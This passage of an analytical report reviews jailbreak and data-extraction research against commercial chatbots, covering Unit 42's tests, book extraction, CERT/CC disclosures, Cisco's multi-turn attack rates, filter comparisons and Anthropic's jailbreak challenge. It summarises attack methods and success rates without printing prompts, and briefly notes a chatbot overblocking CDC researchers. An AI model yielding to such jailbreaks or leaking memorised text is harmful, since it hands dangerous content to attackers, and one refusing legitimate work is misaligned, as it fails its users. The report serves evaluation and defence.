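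Alignment can also hide memorisation from ordinary tests. Nasr and colleagues took 1,000 passages that ChatGPT had already revealed and gave the model the beginning of each. It completed only 3.5% of them correctly, while a related OpenAI model without the conversational training completed 75%.

Later research has found other ways to extract memorised text. One of them, in *Retracing the Past* (2025), requires further training of an aligned model, which users of a website cannot do. The more relevant evidence comes from Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, who tried to extract 13 books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. These are their results for the first Harry Potter novel:

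| Model | Share of the book extracted | Jailbreak needed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes |

Ahmed and colleagues counted only nearly verbatim passages of at least 100 words. As a control, they tried to extract a novel published after all four models' training data ended. The extraction failed, as expected if the models were reproducing memorised text. They warn against ranking the models by these figures because the settings differed between models.

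The Harry Potter figures are also far from typical. Most of the group's experiments recovered 10% of a book or less, even though it mostly chose books that another model was known to have memorised heavily. The results show that commercial models with safeguards can still release long stretches of training data. They don't show what the 17 products would have leaked in November 2024, because the group worked through APIs with models newer than Unit 42's test. Ahmed and colleagues notified the four companies on 9 September 2025, and three months later the method still worked on some of the systems.

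## The companies' response and later tests, February 2025 to December 2026

No maker of the 17 products appears to have responded publicly to the study. Unit 42 did not name the products because it could not test every product on the market and did not want to create false impressions of particular providers. It shared its findings with the other members of the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of security companies that exchange information about threats. Unit 42 does not say whether it also told the companies whose products it had jailbroken.

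The study got little press coverage. One news report, GBHackers' *Researchers Jailbreak 17 Popular LLM Models to Reveal Sensitive Data*, mostly summarises Unit 42's article, but it wrongly links storytelling to data leakage, and its headline incorrectly calls the 17 products models.

Naming the weakest products would have helped attackers, and the published table of ticks and crosses was too crude for a fair ranking. But anonymity also meant that no company had to explain its results or promise a fix, and outsiders could not check whether a fix had worked. The maker of App14, which appeared to leak training data, may have blocked the attack within days or not at all, and its users cannot find out because they do not know which product App14 is.

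### Companies that researchers named or notified

Unit 42 had named a company in an article published only weeks earlier, in January 2025. *Recent Jailbreaks Demonstrate Emerging Threat to DeepSeek* describes three successful multi-turn jailbreaks of a DeepSeek model. The article contains no reply from DeepSeek and does not mention any contact with the company. Unit 42 clarified the text on 31 January without stating what it had changed.

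A better-documented case involves the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a US group that passes reports of security flaws to the companies concerned and later publishes them. CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) lists eight affected services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Gemini. CERT/CC notified Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral and OpenAI on 6 March, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April, and published the advisory on 25 April.

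In CERT/CC's advisory, only DeepSeek's entry includes a statement. The company argued that the model had made up the "system prompt" in the report, classed the problem as a traditional jailbreak rather than a flaw in the system's architecture, and promised to keep improving its protections. CERT/CC recorded that it had received no statement from the other six companies. Yet it also wrote in the advisory that various vendors, which it did not name, had provided statements and altered their services to prevent the jailbreak. The advisory also lists DeepSeek as affected by the first jailbreak in one place and as "not affected" in another.

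Still, users of these services could learn that the problem concerned them, and The Hacker News named seven of the eight. In a separate advisory on a jailbreak of ChatGPT alone, CERT/CC reports that OpenAI had mitigated the problem and quotes a company spokesperson thanking the person who disclosed it.

In July 2026 the press reported a test of named chatbots by the network equipment company Cisco. Constantin's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (2026) says the researchers obtained information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns of conversation. Vivek's *Experts find it’s easy to manipulate AI chatbots into coughing up bioweapon* (2026) also attributes the failures to persistent conversation. The story drew on reporting by the Wall Street Journal, which had found that real users were asking such questions too. Digi.no's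 *KI-chatboter blir lurt til å gi oppskrifter på biologiske våpen* (2026) puts the number of these users in the hundreds and adds that the lack of government regulation had drawn reactions from several US politicians. A study that doesn't name the products it tested is much less likely to put that kind of pressure on a company.

Researchers who report a jailbreak privately may not get paid for it. Many companies run bug bounties, which reward outsiders for finding security flaws, but Anthropic excludes jailbreaks and harmful content from its public programme and asks people to report them by email. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes a separate programme that offered up to $25,000 for a verified universal jailbreak, one that works across many forbidden requests. That programme tested filters on Claude 3.7 Sonnet that target information about chemical,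 biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A story that made Claude write malware would not have qualified under either programme.

Jailbreaks also fit badly into the usual system for disclosing software flaws. A company can often fix a flaw in code permanently, but a filter that blocks one wording of a jailbreak may miss the next, as OpenAI's first filter against repeated tokens did. In September 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, and the National Cyber Security Centre published work on how far disclosure practices from cyber security could be adapted to AI safeguards.

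### The advice to use the strongest filters

Unit 42 advises companies to filter both prompts and replies, combine several types of filter, and use the strongest settings. As evidence, it repeats a claim from its work on Bad Likert Judge that filters cut the attacks' success rate by an average of 89.2 percentage points. That is impossible, because the highest rate in that experiment was 87.6%. If the figure is instead a relative reduction, filters would have lowered that highest rate to about 9.5%, and roughly one attempt in ten would still have succeeded.

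The article on Bad Likert Judge contains a similar error. Unit 42 puts the jailbreak's average effect at more than 60% in the summary and at over 75 percentage points in the results. The second figure cannot be right, because one model's attack success rate rose by only 28 points and another's averaged 32% across all categories with the jailbreak. Even if the other four models' rates had all risen from zero to 87.6%, the average increase would have been below 70 points.

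A more serious problem is that Unit 42 tested filters on models where it could switch them on and off, while the 17 products may already have had filters running. The high jailbreak success rates on the products could mean that filters were missing or that they failed. Adding filters is good advice if they were missing, but if they failed, the companies would need better ones, and the study does not show which filters work.

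Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market*, completed before 10 March 2025, compared the filters of three unnamed cloud platforms at their strictest settings, with the same model behind each. It used 123 jailbreak prompts, which had all worked in earlier research according to human evaluators, and 1,000 harmless prompts.

| Platform | Jailbreak prompts that the input filter blocked | Harmless prompts that the input filter blocked |
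|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 (52.8%) | 1 (0.1%) |
| 2 | 112 (91.1%) | 6 (0.6%) |
| 3 | 114 (92.7%) | 131 (13.1%) |

Even at its strictest setting, Platform 1 missed almost half of the jailbreak prompts. Platform 3 caught only two more jailbreak prompts than Platform 2 but blocked 125 more harmless ones, most of them mathematics questions, so the strictest filter was not clearly the best. A company that followed Unit 42's advice on Platform 3 might soon turn the filter down because ordinary users complained.

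Filters on the model's replies caught two harmful responses on Platform 1, one on Platform 2 and none on Platform 3. These counts are hard to interpret because the model often refused on its own, leaving the filters nothing to block. The comparison used only single-turn prompts, so it did not test Crescendo or Bad Likert Judge. Role play, which had worked well on the 17 products, was one of the strategies that got past the input filters.

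Excessive blocking can do harm. Constantin reports that Claude blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) during a hantavirus outbreak.

Palo Alto Networks has a commercial interest in the subject. Unit 42's article promotes the company's security products in its summary and conclusion as a way to control risks from employees' use of public AI tools. The DeepSeek article contains the same passage, and GBHackers repeated the recommendation. High success rates help sell such products, and readers have to trust Unit 42's judgment of what counted as a success. However, the article also reports almost no leakage of personal or training data and states that most AI models are safe when people use them responsibly.

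### Tests of newer models

Cisco published two large tests after Unit 42's study. Both used automated attacks on models rather than on finished products with their own system prompts and filters.

In *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025) tested eight open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They sent each model 1,024 single-turn prompts and a series of multi-turn attacks by another model, and used a language model to judge the results. On average, single-turn attacks succeeded 13.11% of the time and multi-turn attacks 64.21%. The multi-turn rates ranged from 25.86% for Google's small Gemma 3 model to 92.78% for Mistral Large 2.

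Chang and colleagues describe the multi-turn rates as two to ten times the single-turn rates, but their figures give a range of 1.7 to 8.5 times. They warn that the automated judge may have made errors in both directions and that repeating the tests might give different results. Cisco sells the testing software they used, and they state that the findings are meant partly to show the value of professional AI security products.

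Conley and Chang (2026) ran the second test, reported in *Proprietary Problems*, on 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. They sent each model 2,006 single-turn prompts and made 6,986 multi-turn attacks in total. They published their results on 27 May 2026, and the table shows a selection.

| Model | Single-turn success rate | Multi-turn success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
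| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |

Multi-turn attacks worked much better than single-turn attacks on some models, including Gemini 3 Pro, but worse on all three Amazon models. Nova 2 Lite had the lowest multi-turn attack success rate of all 15 models, yet about a third of the single-turn attacks on it succeeded. This is further evidence against a general rule that multi-turn jailbreaks are stronger.

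The two Grok results differ only in whether the model's reasoning mode was on, and turning it on halved the success rate of multi-turn attacks. Model size also mattered. Unexpectedly, GPT-5.4 failed about twice as often under multi-turn attack as its smaller versions, Mini and Nano. A company could therefore change its product's resistance to jailbreaks considerably by changing the default model or settings, even if the filters stayed the same.

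Grok's 88.30% is probably the source of the 88% in the full headline of Constantin's article about biological weapons. If so, the headline is misleading, because Grok is not one of the three chatbots the article names, and Conley and Chang calculated the rate across many kinds of harmful request.

Unit 42 ran its own automated jailbreak tests in 2026, returning to the subject. Techzine's *AI chatbots can still tell you how to make a bomb* reports that all the models, open and closed, gave information about explosives under some conditions. Unit 42 again did not name the models, and Techzine gives no success rates. The researchers also found content filters particularly easy to get around and recommended testing them against attackers who keep changing their prompts. This usefully corrects the earlier advice, which presented filters mainly as a solution.

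AISI measures resistance by the effort its own experts need. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, draws on two years of tests. According to UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025), the time the experts needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours, a roughly 40-fold increase. The government's summary, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, adds that every system tested could still be bypassed in some way and that protection still varied between companies.

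This is the best evidence that safeguards have improved, because it compares the work of one organisation over time. However, it measures only the effort needed to find a jailbreak, and other people may be able to copy one in seconds even if it took hours to find. Automation may also reduce that effort again. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

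Anthropic also reduced the share of jailbreaks that succeeded, but did not stop them all. Its *Constitutional Classifiers* describes filters for prompts and replies that the company trained on artificially generated examples. The filters lowered the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, according to MSPoweruser's *You won't easily jailbreak Anthropic's Claude AI models anymore*.

Anthropic then invited the public to break the system. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports 339 participants and more than 300,000 chat interactions. Four teams passed all eight levels, one of them with a single universal jailbreak, and shared $55,000. The filters focus on a narrow set of weapons, so these results do not show how Claude would handle the requests for malware, hateful content or criminal advice in Unit 42's test.

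### Why the rates do not show a trend

Unit 42 and Cisco both tested Crescendo, but a simple comparison of their results would be misleading. Crescendo succeeded in 43.2% of Unit 42's attempts to obtain harmful content from the products in 2024. Its average success rate was about 64% in Cisco's 2025 test of open models and 20.04% in Cisco's 2026 test of closed models. Compared with Unit 42's figure, Cisco's 2025 result would suggest that AI had become easier to jailbreak, while its 2026 result would suggest that it had become harder.

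Neither conclusion would be justified, because almost everything else differed between the tests. Unit 42's researchers typed their prompts into websites and judged the replies themselves, while Cisco attacked models directly with automated tools. The requests also differed. Conley and Chang deliberately included many prompts with high success rates, and warn that their figures do not estimate how often such failures happen in the real world.

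The two studies may also define an attempt differently. Unit 42 replayed whole jailbreaks and counted each as one attempt. Conley and Chang counted 6,986 attacks in 1,456 conversations, or about 4.8 per conversation. If most conversations contained several failures before a success, the share of conversations in which the attacker eventually succeeded would be higher than the published success rate.

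A success rate also does not measure how much harm the output could do. OpenAI rated both GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 "High" for biological risk, according to Constantin. If a newer model can give more information about dangerous subjects, a successful jailbreak could do more harm, even if jailbreaks succeed less often.

To measure a trend, researchers would have to send the 2024 prompts to the same products again and judge the replies by the same standard. Only Unit 42 could do this, because only it knows which products it tested and has the full set of prompts.
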